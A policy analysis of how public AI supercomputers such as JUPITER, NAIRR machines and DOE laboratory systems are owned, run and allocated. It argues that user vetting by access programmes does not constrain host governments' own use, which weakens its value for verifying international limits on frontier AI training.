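# Host-state control of public AI supercomputers and the limits of user vetting

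## What is a public AI supercomputer, and who owns, runs and uses it?

A public AI supercomputer is a large computer, built around chips suited to artificial intelligence, that a government wholly or mainly funds and opens to outside users through an access programme. University researchers, public laboratories and small companies apply for time on it, and the programme chooses which projects receive it. These machines developed from shared scientific supercomputers, which researchers use to simulate weather, materials or the inside of a star, and many are also still used for that work.

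Public AI supercomputers matter to AI governance because some proposals for international limits on AI would restrict the largest training runs but leave research machines open for science. A country that signed such an agreement would want to know how its rivals were using their research machines. Access programmes already check the people who apply, but those checks don't cover the host government, whose control over the machine varies considerably between arrangements.

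### Nodes, chips and FLOP

A supercomputer consists of nodes, each roughly one computer with its own processors and memory. A fast internal network joins the nodes so that thousands of them can work on one problem. In an AI supercomputer, most nodes have several AI chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), which do many multiplications and additions at the same time. An AI model's computation consists largely of this arithmetic.

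The number of chips varies widely. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists the university machines open to American researchers through a national programme. DeltaAI in Illinois, with 456 NVIDIA H100 chips, and Vista in Texas, with 608 of the related Grace Hopper chips, are among the largest of these. JUPITER, the European machine at Jülich in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes plans for Solstice, a machine with 100,000 chips of a newer generation.

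Programmes usually grant time in node-hours or GPU-hours. A node-hour is one node running for one hour, so a hundred nodes for one hour and one node for a hundred hours both use 100 node-hours. If a node has four GPUs, one node-hour is four GPU-hours. Dahan and colleagues give applicants an example: a class of 150 students, each using a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, needs 3,000 GPU-hours. Vista could supply that in about five hours with all its GPUs running.

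Hours of machine time are a poor guide to how much arithmetic a computer did, because a new chip does far more in an hour than an old one. The usual unit of arithmetic is the FLOP, one operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOPS means FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the founding law of Europe's joint supercomputing programme, defines "exascale" as 10^18 operations per second. JUPITER just reaches that speed. *JUPITER Booster*, its entry in TOP500, the standard ranking of supercomputers, gives a measured speed of 1,000 petaflops, or 10^18 operations per second, and a theoretical peak of 1,226 petaflops. At the measured speed, it would perform about 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds).

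That figure depends on the kind of arithmetic. The ranking uses the high-precision numbers that physical simulations need. AI training can use much less precise numbers, which the chips process faster. The body that owns JUPITER, EuroHPC JU (2025), therefore advertises up to 80 × 10^18 operations per second for AI, using 8-bit numbers and a shortcut that skips zeros. Both speeds are accurate but differ by a factor of eighty, so a treaty that set limits in FLOP would have to specify which arithmetic it counted. Real training runs also fall well short of the peak speed.

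To train a model, developers feed it large amounts of data and adjust its internal numbers, often billions of them, step by step until its outputs improve. A large training run uses thousands of chips in close coordination for weeks or months. Running a finished model, called inference, leaves those numbers fixed and uses them to produce answers. A single answer takes very little computing, but serving millions of users takes a lot. The same chips can do both, as well as climate simulation, so counting a machine's chips shows its capacity but very little about its current use. EuroHPC JU lists training language models among JUPITER's applications, along with climate simulations and digital twins of the human heart.

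### Four roles

A public AI supercomputer involves four roles, and one body may fill several of them. The owner holds legal title. The operator employs the staff who run the machine day to day, including the administrators who control which programs run and who can log in. The funder pays for the purchase, the electricity or both. The users submit the programs to be run.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) contracts out the operation of all but one of its laboratories, according to Higinbotham's overview of them. The federal government owns these laboratories, and a university, company or nonprofit manages each one. The model dates from the wartime Manhattan Project. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*, it lets the government set research objectives and exercise controls over security, safety and spending while the contractor handles daily operations.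 The document's list of contractors, whose dates are several years old, names UT-Battelle for the Oak Ridge laboratory and the University of California for the Berkeley laboratory.

These contractors have little independence on large questions. The Department of Energy contract for Berkeley requires the university to carry out the missions and programmes that the department assigns. Officials grade each contractor's performance every year, and the grade affects its fee and its chance of extra years on the contract, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science National Laboratories*. The DOE Office of Science's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists the department's ability to replace the contractor without wholesale disruption of the laboratory as an advantage of the model.

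When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds a supercomputer at a university, the university normally owns and operates it. The university's own employees install, maintain and monitor the equipment. ACCESS, the programme that allocates time on many of these machines, calls such a site a "resource provider". The site's staff review projects' progress and approve requests to use its resources. The NSF attaches conditions to its funding, but it does not employ the administrators or own the building.

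Europe has a third arrangement. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is an EU body in Luxembourg whose members include the EU and a number of states. Under the 2021 regulation, it buys and owns "high-end" machines (exascale or above) and co-owns "mid-range" ones with public authorities of the host country. The EU pays up to half the cost of a high-end machine and up to 35% of a mid-range one, and the host country, or a group of countries, covers most or all of the rest. An operator, which the EU calls the hosting entity, runs each machine in the host country. For JUPITER, Badwaik and Bode (2025) name the Jülich research centre as the hosting entity and list EuroHPC, a German federal ministry and a ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia as the bodies that procured it.

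Ownership in the European arrangement can also change. EuroHPC's board may transfer a high-end machine to the hosting entity five years after it passes its acceptance test, and the regulation requires a transfer for mid-range machines once they have fully depreciated. A machine's host and operator can also differ, as with Arrhenius, a Swedish machine that Linköping University hosts and a national infrastructure body operates (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

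| Arrangement | Owner | Operator | Main funder | Outside users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy laboratory (Oak Ridge) | Federal government | Contractor | Department of Energy | Researchers with accepted projects |
| University machine with NSF funding (DeltaAI) | Normally the university | The university's computing centre | National Science Foundation | Mainly researchers and educators in the US |
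| EuroHPC machine (JUPITER; Arrhenius) | EuroHPC if high-end; EuroHPC and host-country authorities if mid-range | National hosting entity or its partner | EU and host country, or a group of countries | Researchers, companies and public bodies in the EU and associated countries |
| UK AI Research Resource (Isambard-AI) | Probably the host university | University of Bristol | UK government | Researchers and smaller companies in the UK |
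| Chinese national supercomputing centre (Wuxi) | Public bodies; exact title unclear | Tsinghua University | Central, provincial and city government | Universities, institutes and companies |

The British and Chinese rows, and the entry on who holds title at an American university, are based on the usual public descriptions of those machines. They are less certain than the rows based on a statute or on official accounts of the contracts.

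The arrangements in the better-documented rows of the table can also change. The Department of Energy announced Solstice and a smaller sister machine, Equinox, as examples of a new model in which government and industry share both the investment and the computing power. A company can then both fund and use a machine on a government site, which the first row of the table doesn't fully describe.

### What the American and European programmes offer

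The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, or NAIRR, is the main American access programme for AI research. It matches researchers with time on university and government machines, rather than on one large computer of its own, and with cloud credits, datasets and access to commercial AI models that companies contribute. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026, but Government Executive (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the National Science Foundation's AI infrastructure. The foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* reports that NAIRR has supported over 800 research projects and has more than 25 private partners.

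In September 2026 the foundation gave NAIRR a permanent office. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) describes a five-year, $35 million award to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run the programme's portal and coordinate the sites together with a centre in Texas. Users must work in the United States for an eligible organisation, but most resources do not require US citizenship. They have twelve months to use their computing time and must make their results openly available.

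EuroHPC's AI Factories are aimed more at commercial users. A 2024 amendment allowed EuroHPC to buy and operate supercomputers designed for AI, and an AI Factory combines such a machine with support for people who build models on it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lists the intended beneficiaries as researchers and other private and public users, with particular attention to start-ups and small and medium-sized companies. EuroHPC's access programme is free for open research and charges market prices for ordinary commercial work. The Council expects the most advanced AI Factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". The regulation provides for larger sites, called AI gigafactories, for very large models.

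Both programmes admit government bodies as ordinary applicants. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, a 2024 call for proposals, lists federal agencies among those eligible, and EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* includes public authorities. The state can therefore appear in the table's last column as well as in the earlier ones. Government applicants go through the same kind of review as anyone else, in which experts judge a written proposal and the programme attaches conditions to the time it grants.

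### A tier for permitted uses

Suppose a group of countries agrees to cap the FLOP that anyone may spend on training a single AI model, and to supervise the largest commercial data centres closely. To let climate research and drug design continue, the countries attach a list of science machines that may stay open for those purposes and for small AI models. These machines form a permitted-use tier, a class of facilities that an AI agreement would leave open for named purposes while it restricted frontier training, which means training models that match or exceed the most capable ones. Using a listed machine for a forbidden training run would be diversion.

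There are good reasons to want such a tier. Closing the machines would prevent a great deal of useful science, and it would be hard to persuade a government to switch off a computer it had just bought for its universities. The access programmes also seem to provide a safeguard already. NAIRR, for instance, publishes the names of its lead researchers and information about the computing time they received, so a foreign official could look them up.

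But that official might read the published list for a machine of 20,000 chips, in which every project concerns proteins or rainfall and every entry is accurate. The list covers the time that the programme gave to applicants, so it would look the same if the host government had asked the operator's own staff to start a large training run outside the programme. The central question is therefore whether another country can learn anything about what the host state does with the machine by checking the users, or whether that country would need some way to inspect the people who run it.

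Governments already use the word "science" for work that a cap on training might forbid. The Department of Energy expects Solstice and Equinox to help researchers "develop and train new frontier models and reasoning models for open science". A tier that admitted any scientific purpose would admit this work, so its drafters would also have to limit the size of training runs on the listed machines, and somebody would have to measure those runs.

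"Host state" means the government that has the machine on its territory and owns it, funds it or can direct those who run it. The degree of control varies within countries as well as between them. In the United States, for example, the federal government owns the laboratory at Oak Ridge, assigns its missions and can replace the contractor that runs it, so it has little need to persuade anyone. At a university with a federal grant, the government can threaten to withdraw money or use whatever powers the law gives it, but it has to work through an institution with its own management and staff.

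EuroHPC's machines fall somewhere in between. JUPITER belongs to EuroHPC JU, not Germany, and EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* shows that representatives of 39 countries and the European Commission sit on the board that directs the organisation. This formally dilutes the host's control, but in practice the host keeps several advantages. The hosting entity may represent the host country under an agreement with its authorities, and the 2021 regulation envisages that only the EU and the states that contribute resources will vote on buying and operating the machines. The people with administrator access work at Jülich, under German law.

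## What does user vetting check, and whom does it bind?

User vetting is the set of checks that an access programme makes on outside applicants before it gives them time on a machine and while they use it. It doesn't cover the administrators who run the machine, because their access comes with their job. A university biologist who wants to train an AI model to predict protein shapes would apply to EuroHPC in Europe or NAIRR in the United States, and the two programmes would check her in broadly similar ways.

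### An application to EuroHPC

EuroHPC has separate calls for different kinds of applicant. The biologist would use EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is open to scientists, public-sector bodies and companies that take part in EU-funded research. Her university must be in the EU or an associated country, according to EuroHPC JU's AI Factories FAQ. She can apply at any time, and reviewers take up waiting proposals on fixed dates (six in 2026). A successful project starts within a month of the date its proposal is taken up and lasts six months.

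The most detailed public account of the review is EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI and Data-Intensive Applications Access Mode* (2024), which covers an earlier version of the call. EuroHPC's peer-review office first checks the online form and project plan for administrative errors. The hosting entity then judges whether the work is technically feasible on its machine, and can reject it outright. Two independent experts then score the proposal out of five on each of three criteria: excellence, innovation and impact, and the quality of the work plan. A proposal needs at least three points on each criterion and ten in total. Proposals that pass receive computing time in the order they arrived, until the time runs out. The current call uses the same criteria, technical review and first-come, first-served allocation, although the pass marks may have changed.

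At this stage nearly all the evidence comes from the applicant. The experts read a plan for a training run and judge whether it is good science and whether the team could carry it out.

If the biologist wins an award, she accepts it online and the hosting entity contacts her about access. Under the 2024 rules, she also promises not to use the results for military purposes. The award is a fixed amount of computing time. On Leonardo, in Italy, each project received 50,000 node-hours, enough to keep about six nodes busy for a year. The pool of 545,865 node-hours had room for ten full awards.

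The hosting entity measures usage with its scheduler, the program that queues and starts users' jobs and records how many nodes each job occupied and for how long. A draft agreement between EuroHPC and the hosting entities of mid-range machines (EuroHPC JU, 2022) has a clause on accounting for access time.

The biologist must submit a final report within three months of finishing. If she doesn't, EuroHPC may refuse future proposals from anyone in her research group. That is the only penalty in the 2024 call details, though supercomputing centres can normally also close a user's account.

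### An application to NAIRR

For NAIRR, the biologist would write a proposal of up to three pages. According to *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), it must include the scientific goal, an estimate of the computing and storage needed, any support she needs from the site, and a list of everyone on the team, including students. At least two reviewers consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether it is ready to start, whether the method is feasible, whether the team has the right experience, and whether the project needs these resources in the amount requested.

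Reviewers closely check how applicants calculate the computing time they request. Michael and Middelkoop give an example of a flawed request for 18,000 node-hours on nodes with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The applicants mentioned earlier experiments that took between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours but didn't explain how they got from those figures to the total. In a request rated excellent in the guide, the applicants plan 200 training runs, cite a measurement of about 500 GPU-hours per run, and divide the work between two machines. An outsider who wants a lot of computing time therefore has to justify it. ACCESS, which allocates some of the same machines, also scrutinizes larger requests more closely, according to its *Allocations Policies*.

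A committee with a representative from every site that supplies resources then matches the approved projects to machines, and may change the amount of computing time or choose a different machine. Dahan and colleagues explain that NAIRR notifies successful applicants within three months, and the site then takes one to three weeks to set them up.

The terms that users accept vary between sites. ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), for example, which users must accept again every twelve months, limits them to work that fits the goals of their approved project. It prohibits them from sharing their accounts, seeking financial gain or trying to get around security controls. The lead researcher must vet everyone she adds to the project, so a user does part of the checking.

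NAIRR also requires progress reports and a final report. If a user on an ACCESS project breaks the rules, ACCESS, the lead researcher or the site can suspend or end that person's access, and ACCESS reports illegal activity to the authorities. TACC, the Texas centre that runs Vista, may also cancel the whole project and its remaining time under its *Usage Policies*.

| Step | Who checks | Subject of the check | Evidence |
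|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Programme office | Applicant and employer | Application form, institutional email address |
| Technical feasibility | Hosting entity (EuroHPC); reviewers and matching committee (NAIRR) | Project | Resource estimate, results of earlier tests |
| Merit | Two independent experts (EuroHPC); two or more reviewers (NAIRR) | Project and team | Written proposal |
| Use of time | Operator | Award holder and team | Scheduler records, system logs |
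| Results | Programme | Lead researcher | Final report; progress reports at NAIRR |
| Breach | Programme or operator; lead researcher at ACCESS | User or whole project | Missing reports, logs, complaints |

The operator appears in this table only as a checker, and the host state appears only if one of its agencies has applied for computing time.

### What the programmes designed vetting to do

The checks suit the problems the programmes had to solve. Researchers want more time than the machines can supply, so the programmes have to choose among them fairly. Axner (2021), in *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures*, lists equitable access and transparent allocation among EuroHPC's policy principles. Expert scoring also helps keep weak projects from wasting expensive machine time. Rules on passwords and shared accounts protect the machine from intruders and careless users.

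The laboratories' own definitions of misuse fit the same purposes. The *Inappropriate Use Policy* of NLR, a US government energy laboratory, defines inappropriate use mainly as making the system hard for others to use or working around established controls. NERSC, the computing centre at the Department of Energy's Berkeley laboratory, bars classified military information and proprietary results, and supports only open research intended for publication.

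Suppose the director of such a centre told the administrators to reserve half the machine for a government training run. They could do so through the normal controls, without stealing a password or submitting a false proposal. A secret run would conflict with a rule such as NERSC's on open research, but the people who apply the rule would be arranging the run. The programmes built vetting to manage outsiders, and an arms-control agreement that relied on it to stop such a run would be using it for a different purpose.

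### The argument in four premises

The case against relying on user vetting has four premises:

1. Vetting is a decision on an application.
2. The programme enforces the conditions of use against the person or body that holds the award.
3. The host's own uses need no application.
4. Those who enforce the conditions answer to the host, either directly or through its funding.

We infer from how the two programmes work that vetting does not constrain the host, though neither programme says this about itself.

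The argument rests mainly on the first three premises. If the host never applies, reviewers have nothing to decide, and the host holds no award that anyone could withdraw. The fourth covers the possibility that the reviewers or the operator's staff might object to the host's use even though the rules gave them no formal role in it. People who get their orders or money from the host are less likely to object.

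**Premise 1** is slightly too narrow, since reporting and logging continue long after the decision, though those duties still follow from an award, which requires an application. A more serious problem is that both programmes also accept applications from government bodies. At NAIRR these include state, local and tribal agencies, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's call. A national weather service that won time through either programme would have to describe its project and report on it, just as the biologist does.

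Vetting would then bind the weather service, but only for that project. The government would still choose which of its projects to submit. It would have little reason to submit a training run it wanted to hide, or a weapons project to a programme that bars military use. Public applications show that government bodies can go through vetting, but not that all of a government's work does.

**Premise 2** holds for both programmes. The force of their penalties also depends on how much the user wants more computing time. A young biologist whose group can't apply again may have lost the only large machine she could use, whereas a ministry that helped pay for the machine has other ways to get access. Operators have obligations under hosting agreements or government contracts and the related audits. These are separate from vetting, and their value depends on what they cover and who can enforce them.

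**Premise 3** is partly technical, since a supercomputer will run any job its administrators permit, with or without a written proposal. The rest depends on each machine's rules. EuroHPC's review covers only the EU's access share, which is 35% of the smaller machines and up to 50% of the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU. National bodies allocate the remainder, and some of them also hold reviews. Axner notes that Sweden had 3.5% of LUMI, a machine in Finland, and that researchers applied for that share through a Swedish national call.

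So a country's share can go through an application process as well. But a state can usually change or suspend a process it set up for itself. Even the EU's share has exceptions. Axner explains that EuroHPC's Governing Board may grant a small percentage without a call, for strategic European projects or in an emergency. A 2026 decision listed on EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page endorses time in 2027 and 2028 for Destination Earth, an EU project to build a detailed digital model of the planet. The premise is probably true of most host states, though how easily they can act on it varies by machine.

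**Premise 4** is strongest where one government department fills several roles. The U.S. Department of Energy's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR)* page says the department offered time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, through the NAIRR portal and kept it running for an extra year to support AI research. The department also controlled the laboratory, so an official checking outside users there would be working for, or alongside, the body whose own use of the machine was in question.

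The link is weaker at a university. When the NSF sought an operator for NAIRR's operations centre, it did specify that the centre would work to goals and requirements set by the NSF and other federal partners. NAIRR also has no statute of its own to protect its review process. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish the programme formally. But the administrators are university employees, the reviewers are researchers with reputations to protect, and the matching committee includes people from many sites. A secret government project would need some of them to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

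EuroHPC is the clearest exception to the fourth premise. Independent experts score the proposals, and the Governing Board approves the selected projects for some of the larger calls. The host has one seat among many on that board, and the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation also allows private industry associations to be members of EuroHPC. A host state such as Germany therefore could not simply instruct EuroHPC to approve a project.

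That independence offers limited protection. EuroHPC's reviewers can reject a bad application from the German government, but they would have no application to review if Germany used its national time on JUPITER. So even if the fourth premise is false, the other three can still leave the host outside the vetting. The programme's independence would matter more if the host took time allocated to the programme, because the programme would then have its own claim to defend.

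### No constraint, or a weak one?

The evidence suggests that vetting doesn't bind the host, but that vetted users make a large diversion harder to carry out unnoticed because they fill part of the machine and leave records. The stronger claim that vetting places no constraint at all on the host goes too far, because it assumes that the machine has enough free time for whatever the host wants to do.

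The size of this effect depends on how much of the machine the vetted users occupy. At least 90% of the capacity of Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer, Nexus, will go to researchers across the country through peer-reviewed applications, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine, robotics and energy*. If a hypothetical 1,000-node machine had the same commitment and its host wanted 500 nodes for three months, the host could take at most 100 from outside the reviewed share and would have to take the other 400 from the vetted users. Those users would lose about 44% of their computing time during that period, and many would complain.

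On a EuroHPC machine of the same size with a 35% EU share, EuroHPC would not review how the other 650 nodes' worth of time was used. The host could take 500 nodes from that share without affecting any project that EuroHPC had approved. National users might still lose time and protest, but they would complain to bodies in the host country.

Records have a similar limit. A foreign analyst could add up the published awards for a machine and look for a large gap between the total and the machine's capacity. On the first machine, the awards might account for 900 of the 1,000 nodes, while on the second, EuroHPC's awards would account for only 350. Even a real gap would be hard to interpret, since idle nodes, repairs, national projects and a secret training run could all produce one. Awards also show the time a programme granted, which may differ from the time users consumed.

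The records can also arrive late. Under the 2024 call, EuroHPC may publish a project's final report and the names of its team from one year after the award period ends. Awards under that call lasted a year, so the public might wait two years from the start of the work, long after a three-month training run had finished.

The scheduler's records would be much more useful, because they should cover every job on the machine, including the host's. But the operator holds these records and could alter them. ACCESS's policy allows logged information to be shared only with cooperating organisations, for purposes such as accounting and security, so a foreign government would have no right to see it.

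## How can a government use its own machine without passing the vetting?

A host state can usually get time on a public AI supercomputer without evading the access programme, because the rules for these machines provide other routes. The host may have a share of the machine that it can distribute as it likes. Some rules let a board or a senior official grant time without a competition, and emergency laws can give a government priority. These routes are lawful under the domestic or EU rules for the machine, but a training run that complies with those rules could still be diversion under an international AI agreement.

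### The host's share of a European machine

The simplest way for a German ministry to train a large AI model on JUPITER without sending a proposal to EuroHPC's reviewers is to use the computing time that the EU doesn't allocate. Under Article 17(4) of the Council of the European Union's 2021 regulation, all of that time goes to the host country or, if a consortium hosts the machine, to the consortium's countries, which divide it among themselves.

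If the EU has the maximum 50% of JUPITER, Germany's half equals about 12,000 chips running all year. Because the shares are of machine time, Germany could in principle use the whole machine for six months, but EuroHPC's users would have to wait and would notice.

The detailed rules in Article 17 concern the EU's share. EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the access rights, peer review is the guiding principle for free access, and the board monitors which countries and kinds of user receive time. The host's share has no matching rules, so German practice determines whether the ministry faces a review. Germany normally distributes time on its largest machines through national calls with scientific reviewers. To bypass these calls, the ministry would need the cooperation of Jülich and of the federal and state ministries that helped pay for JUPITER, but not EuroHPC's approval.

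A host in a consortium has less freedom. Finland shares LUMI with partner countries such as Sweden, so a Finnish ministry that wanted all the computing time outside the EU's share would have to persuade the partners to give up their portions.

A host can also wait five years, after which ownership of the machine can be transferred to it. The regulation's preamble lists the purposes of the transfer as "decommissioning, disposal or any other use". The EU's share of time on a EuroHPC machine depends on its contribution, so that share would presumably end with the transfer unless the hosting agreement provided otherwise. The host would then control all the time on the machine, although the chips would be old by AI standards.

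A country can also build a machine itself and have it join the European network. The Council of the European Union's 2026 regulation created a "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" for advanced national machines that perform at least as well as an established EuroHPC machine. EuroHPC must connect a machine with the seal to its network if the country asks. The country may offer EuroHPC some of the machine's computing time, but it doesn't have to. If an AI agreement defined its permitted-use tier as "machines in the EuroHPC network", the tier could include machines whose computing time the host entirely controlled.

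### What counts as a permitted purpose

Article 16(1), the regulation's general rule on purposes, covers the whole machine, so the ministry would have to follow it whichever share it used. In the original 2021 wording, use of the machines "shall focus on civilian applications". This rule applied "without prejudice to" Article 17(9), an exception covering security and defence, so the exception prevailed where the two conflicted.

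The word "focus" left room for some military work. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, is stricter and requires an "exclusive focus on civil applications". A supercomputer that spent most of its time on weather and medicine and the rest on defence could arguably still focus on civilian applications, and Article 16(1) didn't specify a percentage. The recitals also allowed cybersecurity work that might have both civilian and military uses.

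Even a strict civilian-use rule would have had the same weakness for an AI agreement as a rule that admits any scientific purpose, because it would have allowed training a frontier model for hospitals and schools. Article 16(1) also set no limit on the size of a training run.

The 2026 regulation replaced Article 16(1) with a version that omits the civilian focus, so the 2021 phrase can no longer be cited as a limit on military use. An explanatory note in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2025) described the change as allowing "civilian and security applications". The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025), the formal opinion that the Council had to seek on the proposal, did not include a civilian focus either.

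Under the current wording, the machines are open to public and private users. Except for those built for industry, they must be used "primarily" for publicly funded research and innovation, "public sector applications", and innovation by smaller companies. The German ministry could probably describe its training run as either of the first two. A defence ministry could at least argue that its own work was a public-sector application, which would have been harder under the old wording.

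Under the amendment, a host state that wants to do security work in its own share no longer has to explain how that work fits a civilian focus. The change doesn't by itself show that the EU plans to move its supercomputers to military work. The Commission's and Parliament's versions both had a recital that listed defence among the sectors needing large amounts of computing, but the Council removed that list from the final text, and research is still one of the main purposes in Article 16(1).

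The 2021 recitals state that use of the machines should "respect international agreements concluded by the Union". If the EU joined an agreement that limited AI training, this sentence would support applying the limits to a whole EuroHPC machine, including Germany's share. Recitals guide interpretation and don't create duties of their own, but under the EU treaties, agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states. The recital doesn't mention agreements that Germany or another host might sign on its own.

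### Time that the EU can grant without a competition

The EU can also bypass ordinary peer review for its own share. Under Article 17(8), the Governing Board sets special access rules for projects that are strategic for the Union. EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) shows how this works for Destination Earth, the EU's digital model of the planet.

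The project asked for computing time on 1 October 2024. EuroHPC's Executive Director assessed whether the request was relevant and sent his conclusions to the European Commission, which agreed that the project was strategic. He then carried out a technical assessment, and the board endorsed it on 27 November. There was no open call and the time was free.

Destination Earth received 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines, including JUPITER, until the end of 2026. Strategic projects were allotted 10% in total, and Destination Earth could use the other 5% until another strategic project needed it. If EuroHPC has half of JUPITER, then 5% of its time is 2.5% of the machine, or about 600 chips running continuously, and 10% is about 1,200 chips. This is useful for a climate model, but far less than the roughly 12,000 chips in Germany's half.

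The German ministry would also find this route inconvenient, and would have little reason to choose it if it wanted to keep a training run quiet. Destination Earth had its own review, by officials instead of independent scientists, and the Commission and a board with many national representatives both had to accept it. The decision also includes a request that the project credit EuroHPC in its publicity.

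Article 17(9) is much stronger. When the Union requests it, the Executive Director must grant direct access for essential health, climate or other emergency services, for crisis management, or for "cases that the Union considers essential for its security and defence". The Union itself judges what is essential, and the paragraph sets no limit on how much time it may request. According to the recitals, such access can be temporary or permanent. The Governing Board adopts the detailed conditions, but the Executive Director has no stated power to refuse.

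The paragraph refers to access to "the EuroHPC supercomputers" without limiting it to the Union's share. But the title of Article 17 concerns the Union's access time, so the natural reading is that any time requested would come out of that share. If the Union tried to take some of Germany's half as well, Germany would have good grounds to object.

Article 17(9) empowers the Union, not the host state. To get time on JUPITER under it, a German defence minister would have to persuade whoever acts for the Union, probably the Commission, that the case was essential to the security of the EU as a whole. The exception makes it easier to use the EU's share for security work, but it adds little to what the host already has under Article 17(4). An agreement binding only Germany would not cover a security project that the Union requested for itself.

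The later amendments kept the exceptions in Articles 17(8) and 17(9). The Governing Board relied on Article 17(8) for Destination Earth after the 2024 amendment created the AI Factories. The 2026 regulation didn't change Article 17, and the new version of Article 16(1) is still subject to Article 17(9).

### AI gigafactories and defence

AI gigafactories have different rules because private companies pay for most of them. The Council of the European Union allows the EU to cover up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and one or more participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. A consortium of companies and other bodies covers the rest. The EU and the states each get access time in proportion to what they have paid.

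These smaller percentages apply to much larger machines. The European Commission expected the most advanced AI Factories to have up to 25,000 processors and gigafactories to have three or four times as many (75,000 to 100,000). If a host country contributed 17%, its share would equal 12,750 to 17,000 processors, which is at least as many as Germany's half of JUPITER, and they would probably be newer. The state's agreement with EuroHPC must set out its access time, its schedule and some reporting duties, but the regulation doesn't require scientific review of the state's projects.

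Article 12b(14)(c) of the 2026 regulation also requires the Governing Board to adopt specific access rules for "projects and activities related to security". Neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's opinion had this clause, so it entered the text in the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The regulation doesn't define "security", and the clause doesn't mention defence, although Article 17(9) mentions both security and defence.

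The host can't write the rules alone, because the board needs the votes of the Union and at least 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of their population. But the security clause covers only the Union's access time, so the host doesn't need it for its own share. The host could also buy more time from the consortium as an ordinary customer, subject to the site's hosting agreement and the public oversight body that the regulation requires.

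A separate regulation, *incentivising defence-related investment in the EU budget* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2025), links gigafactories to defence more directly. It amends several EU funding programmes to support rearmament. According to its recitals, gigafactories should become "key infrastructure" for rapidly expanding the use of AI in defence technologies. In the recitals, AI Factories and gigafactories are also described as essential to competitiveness in several fields, including the defence industry and research with potential civilian and military uses.

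The binding articles go less far. They add the deployment and operation of AI Factories and gigafactories to the aims of the Digital Europe Programme, one of the funds that pay for EuroHPC's machines. They also make digital capacities such as AI gigafactories an aim of the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds infrastructure, and add defence to the public-interest areas where Digital Europe may support the use of supercomputing and AI. The regulation doesn't reserve chips for an army or give a defence ministry access to the machines.

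Still, it affects how much weight a foreign government should give to the European access programmes. EU lawmakers have written that they expect defence to benefit from these sites. If an AI agreement listed a gigafactory as a research facility, some defence work there would comply with the host's own law, so an inspector couldn't treat a defence ministry visit as evidence of diversion.

### Government time on American machines

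At the US Department of Energy's laboratories, the government has to persuade fewer bodies. The department divides time on its most powerful open machines, at Oak Ridge and Argonne, among three main channels. The largest, INCITE, is an open competition that normally allocates about 60%. A second competition, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge, allocates roughly 20% to 30% to projects that serve the department's mission. Each laboratory's director distributes the remaining 10% to 20%. The percentages vary by machine and year.

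The second channel has its own peer review, but the department chooses the priorities and makes the awards. The channel's stated purposes have included national emergencies as well as energy research. The director's share is even more flexible, since laboratories use it for pilot projects, urgent work and their own strategic aims. On a machine with 100,000 chips, the size planned for Solstice, a 10% discretionary share would equal 10,000 chips running all year. This figure only illustrates the scale, because Solstice's industrial partners may have different arrangements.

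The department sets most of these divisions by policy and can revise them. A 2004 law on high-end computing commits it to offering competitive, merit-reviewed access to its leading machines, so it probably couldn't abolish the open competition without Congress. But it could legally shift time towards mission work for a year.

The Genesis Mission, a national programme for AI in science, gives the department another way to direct its machines. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Secretary to "establish and operate" a shared system called the American Science and Security Platform. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, datasets and AI models, and must support "large-scale model training".

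The Secretary lists at least 20 national science and technology challenges in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The president's science adviser then coordinates an expanded list with other agencies. Participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on those challenges, as far as the law and their budgets allow. Officials therefore set the government's research aims and assign agencies to the platform without a scientific competition between agencies and outside users.

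The order requires vetting to "the highest standards" for users and collaborators who seek access. This requirement appears in a section on work with external partners, alongside rules for non-federal collaborators, and the Secretary sets the procedures. Even if the department applied those procedures to federal staff too, the vetting would establish who could safely use the platform but wouldn't stop the department from deciding to train a large model.

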